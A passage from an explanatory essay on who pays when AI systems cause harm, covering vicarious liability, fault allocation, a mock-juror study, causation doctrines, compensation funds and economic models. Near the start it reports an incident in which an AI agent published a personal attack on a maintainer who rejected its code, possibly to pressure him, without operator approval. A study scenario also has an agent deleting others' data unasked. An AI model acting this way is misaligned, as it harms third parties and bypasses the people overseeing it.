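| The agent, which pursued an aim nobody gave it | An employee on a "frolic", doing something unrelated to the job | Not liable for the agent's conduct; the developer is strictly liable for a defective design |

To decide which rule applies, a court would examine the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

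1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the agent have permission to take the step?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected a third party, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

Yao applies the framework to an incident from February 2026. A software maintainer rejected code from an AI agent and reported that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared.

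The operator had set a goal and given the agent permission to blog. The post was high-risk because it could damage a stranger's reputation and nobody had approved it. It is harder to decide whether the attack served the operator's goal. If it was meant to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, it did, and the contractor rule applies. If it served some new aim, such as revenge, the agent was on a frolic. Yao thinks the agent was drifting towards a frolic when it wrote the attack, but that the system should have required confirmation before publication. The developer or deployer may therefore bear primary liability for letting the agent publish accusations without review. The operator's share depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

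Small changes to the facts would move responsibility back to the operator. An operator who had read and approved the draft would be its publisher, and the maintainer would have an ordinary defamation claim. If the operator had switched on an autonomous mode after a specific warning about false accusations, Yao would assign the operator a larger share of the fault. General permission to send replies would not excuse the developer, because a user who gives it does not expect the agent to make up accusations.

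The contractor rule works less well for an agent than for a human. A person harmed by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an agent, so Yao transfers liability to whoever built or supplied it. That helps the person harmed if a wealthy company built or supplied the agent. The agent in this incident ran on a setup like OpenClaw, software that people host themselves, so its operator may also have deployed it and kept its logs. Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled them, which here could be the operator.

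The frolic rule also gives users less protection than Yao suggests. An employee's frolic frees the employer from vicarious liability, but not from liability for carelessly hiring or supervising the employee. A user who gives an agent a public blog and never reads it can be careless in the same way. In California, AB 316 would stop that user from blaming the agent's autonomy.

### Should users pay?

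The best argument for holding users liable is that they know what an output is for and can often check it. A model company cannot easily tell whether a request for legal precedents is for a court brief or a novel, but Feldman knew. If each of his sixty citations took three minutes to look up, he could have checked them all in three hours. If only developers were liable, lawyers like him would have less reason to check their citations.

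Many users, however, cannot tell how often an AI system makes mistakes. Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the pharmacy chatbot's dosage answers is dangerous. A woman who asks it 20 questions a year for 50 years has less than a 10% chance of receiving a dangerous answer, so she will almost certainly come to trust it. The pharmacy, by contrast, can find the problem by testing the chatbot with 30,000 questions. Most individuals also could not pay a $100,000 award, so holding them liable would often leave the victim with little.

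Users may also become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a person who takes the blame protects the system and its makers in the same way. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots made serious errors that caused a stall. Years of relying on automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, so they were poorly prepared to take over.

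Asking users to confirm an agent's actions could create the same problem. A user who has to approve forty steps a day will soon approve them without reading, and the log will record consent to every one. Yao acknowledges that users may become used to such requests. A court should therefore consider both who approved the action and whether the user had a realistic chance of noticing the error. Feldman had that chance with every citation, but the daughter had little reason to doubt her pharmacy.

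The father is unlikely to sue his daughter, since he needs a defendant who can pay. The pharmacy and the model company have more reason to blame her, especially where each defendant pays only its own share of the loss. If a jury held the daughter 30% responsible under such a rule, the companies would save $30,000, and her father could recover that amount only from her. Researchers have begun to use mock jurors to study how people assign blame when AI is involved.

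## Dividing the loss among several parties, or when one is missing

Suppose a jury finds that everyone in the pharmacy case was partly at fault. It assigns 10% to the father, who ignored the maximum dose printed on the packet, 30% to his daughter, 40% to the pharmacy and 20% to the model company. The loss is still $100,000, but the daughter has no money. How much the father receives depends on how the law treats his 10% share and her 30% share.

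### Four rules for the same loss

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, so the father can recover up to $90,000. Under the American rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. (English lawyers use the same phrase for a rule that only reduces the award.) Maryland's highest court declined to abandon the American rule in 2013, but most states now use some form of comparative negligence, often barring recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Under a 50% bar, a father who was 49% at fault would recover $51,000, and one who was 50% at fault would recover nothing.

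The daughter cannot pay her $30,000 share of the father's $90,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole $90,000 from any one defendant, so he would choose one of the companies. Under proportionate liability, the pharmacy owes him $40,000 and the model company owes him $20,000, and he cannot collect the remaining $30,000.

| Father's own fault | Between the defendants | He receives if everyone can pay | He receives if his daughter cannot pay |
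|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Proportionate liability | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Either rule | $0 | $0 |

The percentages compare how badly each party behaved, not how much of the injury each caused. If the father would have stayed well without the model company's carelessness, the company caused all of his illness, and so did the pharmacy. Joint and several liability is therefore less harsh on the company than it looks, even though the company might have to pay $90,000 for 20% of the fault. Somebody has to bear the daughter's $30,000, and proportionate liability places it on the person with the smallest share of the fault.

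Some states compromise by dividing the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that American courts and statutes usually divide it in proportion to fault and rarely split it equally. The father, the pharmacy and the model company have 10, 40 and 20 points of fault, or 70 in total, so the father absorbs a seventh of the missing $30,000, about $4,286, and receives $85,714.

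Several states also use a threshold here. Where it is 51%, only a defendant with most of the fault can owe the whole award, so the pharmacy, at 40%, would owe only its own $40,000. English courts generally apply joint and several liability to a single, indivisible injury, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does the same for companies liable for the same damage. In either place, the daughter's lack of money would cost the father nothing as long as at least one liable company could pay.

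### Where jurors put the machine's share

The jury's form had no line for the chatbot, because a chatbot is not a legal person. Jurors may blame it all the same, and the share they would have given it must go to somebody else. Real verdicts do not show where it goes, so Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 Americans, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four written cases, all involving a loss of $100,000:

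- Fake kidnapping. A fan clones an influencer's voice crying for help, using one AI tool and several ordinary programs, and posts the recordings online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without phoning her.
- Weight-loss plan. A man with a kidney condition asks a friend for a diet. The friend gets one from a chatbot, with a warning for kidney patients, and adds his own advice to fast. The man ignores the warning, and the fasting puts him in hospital.
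- Leaked manuscript. An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to a chatbot whose maker trains it on uploads. The chatbot later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book.
- Data loss. A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to speed up his website. It deletes records belonging to a shop owner who shares the server and has ignored advice to make backups.

After some training in what counts as legal fault, the participants went through three phases.

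1. They divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system could not bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how fault turns into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

In the first phase, 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Participants did so far more often when the system's deployer had contributed to the harm. About 40% of those who judged the manuscript case and 37% of those who judged the lost-data case faulted the system, against 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used were hardly more likely to blame the machine. One of them reasoned that the agent deserved the most blame because it had deleted business data without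 checking with anyone.

Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of what happened to this blame. They illustrate the difference between the measures with three participants who gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase and then diverged.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
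| Participant P099, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant P033, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take over the system's whole 15%, as P167 decided, and any of it that goes to the victim or the user counts as leakage. P099 leaked eight points by this measure, two to the victim and six to the user. Under the proportional measure, the three remaining parties need only keep their relative shares. Dividing the victim's 10, the deployer's 40 and the user's 35 by their total of 85 gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. P099 entered these figures, so P099 leaked nothing by this measure. P033 leaked by both measures.

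Under comparative negligence, P033's revised position would reduce the novelist's maximum award from $90,000 to $75,000. If the editor could not pay and liability was proportionate, the novelist would collect $30,000 from the deployer, compared with $55,000 under P167's division.

By the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. It went only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (Two records had given the machine all the fault, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

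The gap between the two figures depends mostly on what one thinks deployers owe. The 73% measures unfairness only if a deployer should answer for everything its system does. American law takes that view of employers, and courts add an employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But courts have not extended this rule to software. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame to the victim or the user once they hear that the machine can bear none, but it amounts to only about 7% of all the usable records. Some of that shift may be ordinary second thoughts, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing this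 about the machine.

### Do jurors bend the facts to reach a result?

A juror who knows that a victim found 50% at fault will recover nothing may be tempted to find 49%. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues taught a third of the participants comparative negligence and proportionate liability, which have no thresholds. Each of the others learned one rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, joint and several liability, a bar on recovery for victims at 50% fault, or joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

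Participants who had learned about a threshold crossed one in only 10 of 258 records, and those who had not did so in 3 of 131. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but pooling them gave a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

The few participants who crossed the 50% line did not mention money. One raised the deployer's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, assuming that the deployer had led the editor to believe the file was safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. Another lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word.

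Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators in states that use proportionate liability could safely make an exception for generative AI. Joint and several liability would apply when two or more parties deploy or use such a system without reasonable care and together cause an indivisible injury by accident. If jurors shift blame from the machine to a user with no money, the victim could still collect the user's share from the deployer. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

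The exception would not help when the blame shifts only to the victim, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. It also means that a careless user who owned a house might have to pay a bankrupt deployer's share. The reassurance about jurors is weaker than it sounds. Under joint and several liability, finding a rich deployer 1% at fault makes it liable for the whole loss. The experiment's best estimate was that this rule increased such findings by 0.6 points, but the data are compatible with an increase of 7.5 points. A simpler remedy for leakage in both directions would be to instruct jurors to treat whatever the system did as the deployer's own conduct. But that would amount to vicarious liability for software, which legislators would have to adopt openly.

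The study is limited in what it can show about real trials. The participants all had university degrees and regularly took part in online research. They read one paragraph per case that briefly stated who could have prevented the harm, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers disagree about that. They did not deliberate, and a jury of twelve might persuade P033 not to blame the novelist, or persuade the others to do so. They also saw their earlier answers at each phase, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. Real juries may be less restrained. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue, who compared real verdicts and found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so would end the claim, though the states may have differed in other ways.

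In all four cases, one company had both developed and deployed the system, so the experiment did not test how jurors would divide fault between the pharmacy and the model company.

### Causes that nobody can separate

Before a court divides fault, it must find that each defendant caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without that defendant's carelessness. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final Legal Statement discusses cases in which every defendant would escape liability under this test. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the Statement's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one run by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold.

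If the river becomes dangerous at 100 units and each of three plants discharges 60, any two are enough to make it dangerous. Each plant can therefore truthfully claim that the river would have been dangerous without it. Under the English law principle of material contribution to damage, each can still be liable. Mishcon de Reya explain that the principle applies when several parties have each breached a duty and materially contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself.

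AI systems could easily produce such a case. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot puts each question to three models and gives the dose that at least two agree on. All three return the same overdose because each developer carelessly trained its model on the same faulty table. Each developer could argue that the other two models would have outvoted a correct answer from its own. Material contribution would defeat this argument, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI.

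The principle is narrow, though. Mandagere notes that it requires more than one wrongdoer, so it would not apply if only one developer had been careless. LexisNexis reports that the Court of Appeal told judges to apply the ordinary test first and use material contribution only if that test cannot settle the case for either side.

English courts make a more generous exception when scientists cannot identify the cause. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not tell which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Mandagere quotes the Taskforce's suggestion that the "black box" nature of AI might lead courts to treat causation differently too.

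That comparison is only partly convincing, because an expert can often rerun a prompt, while nobody can test whether a worker would still have fallen ill without one of the employers. Even if a court applied the exception, a victim might not recover the full loss. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, and Parliament restored full liability only for mesothelioma.

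### Colorado's rule and the causal graph

Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, requires courts in certain discrimination cases to allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". If a jury found an employer 70% and its software supplier 30% at fault for a job applicant's $50,000 loss, the employer's share would be $35,000 and the supplier's $15,000. The statute does not create joint and several liability, so if the supplier were bankrupt, the applicant would lose the $15,000 unless another law allowed them to recover it.

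A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. An employer that used a scheduling program to rank job applicants would probably be solely liable for the result. The statute also avoids part of the leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found, because it allocates fault only between developers and deployers and does not allow a court to assign any to the claimant unless existing law already does.

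The rule applies only to claims under state anti-discrimination law, and only when the technology materially influenced an important decision, such as one about a job or a university place. Mondaq's *Colorado replaces landmark AI Act* adds that the definition excludes consumer chat tools that nobody contracted for or intended for such decisions. The act creates no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The father's claim about a wrong dose would fall outside the rule.

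A court that has to divide fault still needs a way to work out what each party contributed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose drawing a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with links showing how each affected the others. For every AI system in the graph, the court would examine three things:

- its goals, as a substitute for intent;
- its ability to predict consequences, as a substitute for foresight;
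- its safety features, as a substitute for the standard of care.

None of this makes the system itself responsible. Its purpose is to lead the court back to the human choices behind the system.

In their example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user can reply that the request was innocent, and the developer can reply that the program has many lawful uses. In the pharmacy case, the graph would run from the model company and the pharmacy through the chatbot to the daughter and her father. If the pharmacy had instructed the chatbot to always name a dose and never send customers to a pharmacist, the chatbot's goal would lead back to the pharmacy. If the model ignored an instruction to refuse doses above the maximum, the model's weak safeguards would lead back to the model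 company.

English law would allow a court to trace responsibility through the chatbot in this way. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an AI system to a child, and a child's act, even a deliberate one, usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm.

The proposal is compatible with Mukherjee and Chang's earlier argument that nobody can separate human from machine contributions, if the graph records who made each decision and not where each idea came from. The graph may show that the pharmacy skipped a check and that the model company shipped a weak safeguard, but it does not produce percentages, so the jury must still decide whether 40% and 20% are fair shares.

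### When nobody knows which defendant did it

Sometimes a victim can name everyone who might have caused the harm but not the one who did. The classic cases involve hunters. In *Drouin and Gillet v. Mangala* (Cour d'Appel de l'Afrique Equatoriale française, 1957), three men hunted elephants with a tracker named Mangala. They wounded one and followed it, although Mangala warned them that this was dangerous. The elephant charged, two or perhaps all three of the hunters fired, and a bullet struck Mangala. Drouin and Gillet carried the same type of gun, so nobody could tell whose shot it was. The elephant fatally injured the third hunter.

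The trial judge had found Drouin and Gillet negligent. The appeal court disagreed, because firing at a charging elephant was normal, but it still held both men liable. They had agreed to hunt together and accepted the risks together, so they had joint custody of all the guns. French courts later applied the same idea to guests who fired a rifle salute at a wedding. In 1994 the Versailles court of appeal limited the idea to cases where the participants took part in a common action and their acts were connected and inseparable.

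California reached a similar result by shifting the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail both negligently fired towards a third man, and birdshot hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California thought it unfair that he should lose because he could not prove which of them had hit him. It required each hunter to show that the shot was not his, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. This rule is called alternative liability and, unlike the French rule, it requires every defendant to have been at fault.

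The *Summers* rule works less well as the number of suspects grows. In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother, while pregnant with her, took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The judges declined to apply *Summers* unchanged because only five of the companies were before the court on appeal, and the one responsible might well not have been among them.

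The majority in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* adopted market-share liability. Each producer pays in proportion to the share of the market it supplied, according to *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, a summary held by Arizona State University's library. The dissenting judge, Frank Richardson, objected that plaintiffs would win damages "without any proof that any defendant caused or even probably caused" their injuries.

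The best defence of the rule is that its errors cancel out over many cases. A company that sold 20% of the pills probably caused about 200 of every 1,000 injuries. If each injury costs $100,000, the company pays $20 million whether it pays a fifth of each of the 1,000 claims or pays those 200 in full.

### Several models, one wrong dose

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot sends each question to one of three models from different companies, and nobody logged which model answered the daughter. The father can still sue the pharmacy for leaving out the dosage check. The missing log matters if the pharmacy is bankrupt, or if it wants one of the companies to share the cost.

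Shared custody fits this case poorly because the three competitors sell to the same pharmacy separately, whereas the elephant hunters took part in a common action. The rule would fit better if agents from several companies had worked together on one task and nobody could tell which one had made the harmful change.

Alternative liability is more promising, because only three companies could be responsible and the father can sue them all. But he must show that all three were careless. If one had tested its model's dosage answers thoroughly, the overdose might have come from that company, and the reasoning in *Summers* would no longer hold.

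Market-share liability has a different weakness, because an AI company's share of sales may not match its share of the danger. The two matched for DES, which all had the same formula, but AI models differ. In the invented figures below, experts have asked each model the daughter's question many times and counted the dangerous answers.

| Model | Share of questions | Dangerous answers per 10,000 | Payment by market share | Payment by share of risk |
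|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | $60,000 | $21,429 |
| B | 30% | 4 | $30,000 | $42,857 |
| C | 10% | 10 | $10,000 | $35,714 |

Each model's share of the risk is its share of questions multiplied by its error rate, divided by the total of those products for all three models. Payment by market share would charge the developer of the safest model the most. Payment by risk is fairer, but it requires testing the old versions of all three models. Sometimes those tests would make a special rule unnecessary. If they showed that model C gave 50 dangerous answers per 10,000, the chance that it produced the overdose would be about 74%, and the father could try to prove his case against its developer in the ordinary way.

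### Indemnities and compensation funds

Companies can also agree in advance who will bear a loss. Suppose the father collects his whole $90,000 from the pharmacy. Without such an agreement, the pharmacy can claim a contribution from the model company according to fault. If the two also split the daughter's missing share in proportion, the pharmacy pays $60,000 and the model company $30,000. If the model company had agreed to indemnify the pharmacy in full, it would bear all $90,000, while the pharmacy would bear the full amount if it had agreed to indemnify the model company.

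In England the pharmacy can seek a contribution without waiting for a lawsuit. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court addresses recoverability of 'voluntarily' incurred loss in negligence* (2025) explains that a party can claim one before anyone has obtained a judgment or settlement against the other wrongdoer. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn that a contract may limit or exclude the claim.

These agreements do not affect the father's claim, but they can let the stronger company make the weaker one pay for its mistakes. Colorado's act therefore voids any clause that would indemnify a developer or deployer for its own part in unlawful discrimination, except when the clause protects a developer whose customer used the system in a way the developer had not intended. Developers and deployers may still buy insurance.

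No contract helps a victim when every possible defendant is bankrupt or unknown, as with the untraceable health newsletter. Road accidents raise the same problem. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from motor insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. France has a similar fund, which it extended in 1966 to hunting accidents in which the shooter was unknown or uninsured. Mangala's case would be a natural candidate for the fund today, although French courts continued to use shared custody in hunting cases after the fund began covering them.

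A fund for AI victims could work in much the same way. Developers and hosting companies would pay a levy, victims would claim from the fund, and the fund could pursue the operator if anyone later found them. If a country had 200 such claims a year at $100,000 each, the fund would need $20 million a year plus its running costs. A levy of 50 cents a year on each of 40 million paid subscriptions would cover the claims.

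The comparison with cars has limits. Most drivers have a registered vehicle and compulsory insurance, so the motor funds deal only with the exceptions. Few AI systems are registered or insured, so a fund might become the main source of compensation for a whole class of harm. Fraud would also be easier, because anyone can produce a dangerous answer with an anonymous program and claim to have followed it, whereas a hit-and-run usually leaves injuries and often a witness. The fund would have to ask for evidence such as the newsletter, proof of when it arrived and medical records showing an overdose. The father could probably supply all of these.

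## Which liability rules lead to safer AI

A compensation fund would pay the father, but it might not prevent the next overdose. If every developer pays the same 50 cents per subscription, a developer that tests its dosage answers pays as much as one that doesn't. A liability rule can do more to prevent injuries, because a company that must pay for them saves money whenever prevention costs less than compensation.

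Economists usually judge liability rules by their total cost, which is the cost of injuries plus the cost of preventing them. By this measure, some injuries cost too much to prevent. A pharmacy that spent $10 million a year to prevent one $100,000 injury would be wasting money that could protect far more people elsewhere. Total cost doesn't depend on who bears it, so a rule can score well and still leave the father without compensation.

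### Care and activity

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand decided whether his absence was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under this Hand formula, skipping a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more useful to compare the burden of each extra precaution with the extra harm it would prevent.

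A court that uses the formula has to know what precautions cost and how well they work. To avoid this problem, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. That party will then decide which precautions are worth taking. The idea is harder to apply when two parties can each prevent a different part of the harm, as the developer and the deployer of a chatbot often can.

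In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell drew another distinction, between care (how safely someone does something) and activity level (how much of it they do). A driver can take care by slowing down, and can reduce their activity level by making fewer trips. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for those accidents too, so they will give up trips that are worth less to them than the expected cost of accidents.

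Courts rarely find a driver careless for making an unnecessary trip, because they would have to know what the trip was worth to the driver. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the driver, who knows the trip's value.

### One chatbot under five rules

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot injures five people a year, at a cost of $100,000 each. The developer can improve the model for $120,000 a year, which would reduce the injuries to two. The pharmacy can compare the chatbot's answers with a standard reference for $60,000 a year, which would halve the injuries whether or not the developer improves the model.

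| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Cost of injuries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer's fix | $120,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Pharmacy's check | $60,000 | $250,000 | $310,000 |
| Both | $180,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 |

Taking both precautions is best. Once the fix is in place, adding the check costs $60,000 and prevents one more injury, avoiding $100,000 in harm. Once the check is in place, adding the fix costs $120,000 and prevents another one and a half injuries a year, avoiding $150,000 in harm.

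We can see what each rule would achieve by assuming that both companies care only about money, can pay whatever they owe and do not bargain with each other.

If the developer alone is strictly liable, it pays $500,000 in damages without the fix, or a total of $320,000 for the fix and the remaining damages, so it makes the fix. The pharmacy owes nothing either way, so it does not spend its $60,000. The total cost is $320,000.

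If only the pharmacy is strictly liable, it checks the answers, because $310,000 is less than $500,000. The developer has no reason to spend anything.

If only users are liable, neither company acts and the total cost stays at $500,000. Users cannot improve the model or install the check. They could in theory refuse to use an unsafe chatbot, but hardly any of them know the error rate. If they ask it a million questions a year, the two precautions would prevent 40 cents of harm per question for 18 cents, which fully informed users would pay.

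If both companies are liable in negligence, and the court applies the Hand formula correctly, each must take its precaution or pay for the harm that its failure causes. The developer will spend $120,000 to avoid paying at least $150,000, and the pharmacy will spend $60,000 to avoid paying at least $100,000, so the total cost falls to $280,000. One person a year is still injured and receives no compensation, because neither company was careless.

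The last rule makes the developer strictly liable but gives the pharmacy a duty to take reasonable care. The pharmacy checks its answers to avoid paying for its own carelessness. The developer would then owe $250,000 without the fix, or pay $220,000 for the fix and the one remaining injury, so it makes the fix. The total cost is again $280,000, but this time the injured person receives compensation.

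| Rule | Developer's fix | Pharmacy's check | Total cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer only | Yes | No | $320,000 | Developer |
| Strict liability, pharmacy only | No | Yes | $310,000 | Pharmacy |
| Liability of users only | No | No | $500,000 | Users |
| Negligence for both | Yes | Yes | $280,000 | Injured person |
| Strict liability for the developer, negligence for the pharmacy | Yes | Yes | $280,000 | Developer |

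Of the two best rules, the mixed rule is more robust because the court has to evaluate only the pharmacy's check, which is much easier than evaluating the developer's training method. If the developer is liable only in negligence and judges cannot tell that a better training method was available, the developer can skip it. The total cost then rises to $310,000, of which the injured bear $250,000.

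The mixed rule can still fail if the jury is too lenient with the pharmacy. With the fix in place but no check, injuries cost $200,000 a year. If each company pays only its own share and the jury assigns the pharmacy less than 30% of the fault, the pharmacy owes less than $60,000 and saves money by skipping the check.

The rules also lead to different levels of activity. Suppose both precautions are in place and the pharmacy could open the chatbot to customers in another country. This would earn it an extra $70,000 a year and cause one more $100,000 injury. Under negligence, the pharmacy expands because it has been careful and will not have to pay for the injury. Under the mixed rule, the developer has to pay for the injury, so it charges the pharmacy at least $100,000 more, and expanding would lose the pharmacy money.

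That is the right result only if the expansion is worth about $70,000 to everyone combined. If the new customers would gain another $200,000 in convenience and better health, strict liability has prevented a useful expansion.

### When a contract can correct the rule

Even under a poor rule, the two companies might reach the best result by bargaining. If only the developer is liable, it still owes $200,000 a year after making the fix. The pharmacy's check would save the developer $100,000 and cost the pharmacy $60,000, so both gain if the developer pays the pharmacy, say, $80,000 to do the check. If only the pharmacy is liable, it could pay the developer between $120,000 and $150,000 to make the fix.

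These bargains produce a net gain of $40,000 when the developer is liable and $30,000 when the pharmacy is. If negotiating and enforcing the contract costs $35,000, only the first is worthwhile. Each side also needs to know roughly what the precautions achieve and be able to check that the other has kept its promises. A pharmacy can show the developer its checking software, but it is much harder for a developer to show a pharmacy that it has trained a model well.

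Users could gain far more from a bargain, since precautions costing $180,000 would save them $400,000. But thousands of customers would have to find one another, agree on the payment and make sure everyone contributed. A small pharmacy is not much better placed, because it has to accept the developer's standard terms. The choice of legal rule therefore matters most for small businesses and the public.

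### When nobody can see how accurate the AI is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, build an economic model around the difficulty of observing a developer's work. They ask whether the developer or the operator should be liable when an expert, such as a doctor, relies on an AI system's false output and a patient suffers. The operator is the person who uses the AI system at work, so the doctor is deployer and user at once. Events happen in this order:

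1. The developer decides in private how much to spend on making its system more reliable, and sets a price.
2. The doctor decides whether to buy it. She knows how good such systems generally are, but not what this developer has spent.
3. The system recommends for or against a risky treatment. If it is reliable in this case, the recommendation is correct. If it is hallucinating, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
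4. The doctor can pay to check a recommendation. A check catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
5. She chooses the risky treatment or a safe one.

In one of their illustrations, with the values read as thousands of dollars, the risky treatment earns the doctor $4,000. It is wrong for 30% of patients, and each failure causes the patient $20,000 of harm and costs the doctor $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Without any advice, she should choose the safe treatment, because the average loss from the risky one is 30% of $24,000, or $7,200, which is more than the $4,000 it earns.

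Under operator liability, the doctor bears every cost of a bad decision, so her private interest matches society's. With these values, she ignores the system if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time, follows its favourable recommendations without checking if it is reliable more than about 89% of the time, and checks in between. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it does not pay for injuries and cannot charge more for an improvement that the doctor cannot see.

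Under developer liability, the developer pays when the doctor follows a favourable recommendation that turns out to be wrong, so it invests in reliability. The doctor now risks only her reputation. Even without advice, her average loss would be 30% of $4,000, or $1,200, far below the $4,000 she earns. She therefore follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

Each rule therefore secures only one of the two precautions. The model's formulas give the following average gain per patient, after subtracting the cost of injuries, checks and investment.

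| Reliability before any investment | Operator liability | Developer liability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,120, with checks and no investment | $990, with no checks and reliability raised to 63% |
| 80% | $2,040, with checks and no investment | $2,190, with no checks and reliability raised to 89% |

Operator liability is better with the weaker system and developer liability with the stronger one, and the two are about equal when the starting reliability is 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be better only if it induces the operator to check, because it never improves the system. If the doctor would not check even when she is liable, developer liability does at least as well, and it does better whenever it leads to investment. They conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves.

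Some of their other results are less intuitive. If the doctor becomes better at catching hallucinations, the developer pays for fewer of them and may invest less than it should. A better starting technology can also do harm by making the doctor stop checking too early. And if the doctor cares a lot about her reputation, developer liability can make her too cautious. She knows she will not bother to check the system's output, so she avoids a system that would be useful if she did.

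They also consider a rule under which the developer is liable only if the doctor checked. This encourages more checking than is worthwhile, since the doctor may check just to pass the liability on. It also frees the developer from liability once systems are so reliable that nobody checks them. An ordinary negligence duty like the pharmacy's would avoid both problems, provided courts applied the Hand formula to the check. A doctor who skipped a check that cost more than the harm it would have prevented would not be negligent, and the developer would still be liable.

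In the model, operator liability would achieve the best possible result if doctors could see how reliable each system was, because developers could then charge for improvements. Publishing independent test results would therefore strengthen the case for deployer liability. Contracts might also help, but De Chiara and colleagues doubt that the parties could verify each other's checks. They also point to laws that forbid companies from limiting their product liability by contract. The legal concern does not apply to a contract in which a developer stays liable and pays a deployer to check.

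The model's conclusions depend on several simplifications. It includes only one developer, so competition cannot reward a reputation for accuracy. In the model, everyone can pay what they owe, and the doctor's ability to catch errors is fixed, although in practice people may get worse at it as errors become rarer and more plausible. The model fits professionals much better than it fits the daughter, who had no practical way to check the dose.

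### Companies that cannot pay

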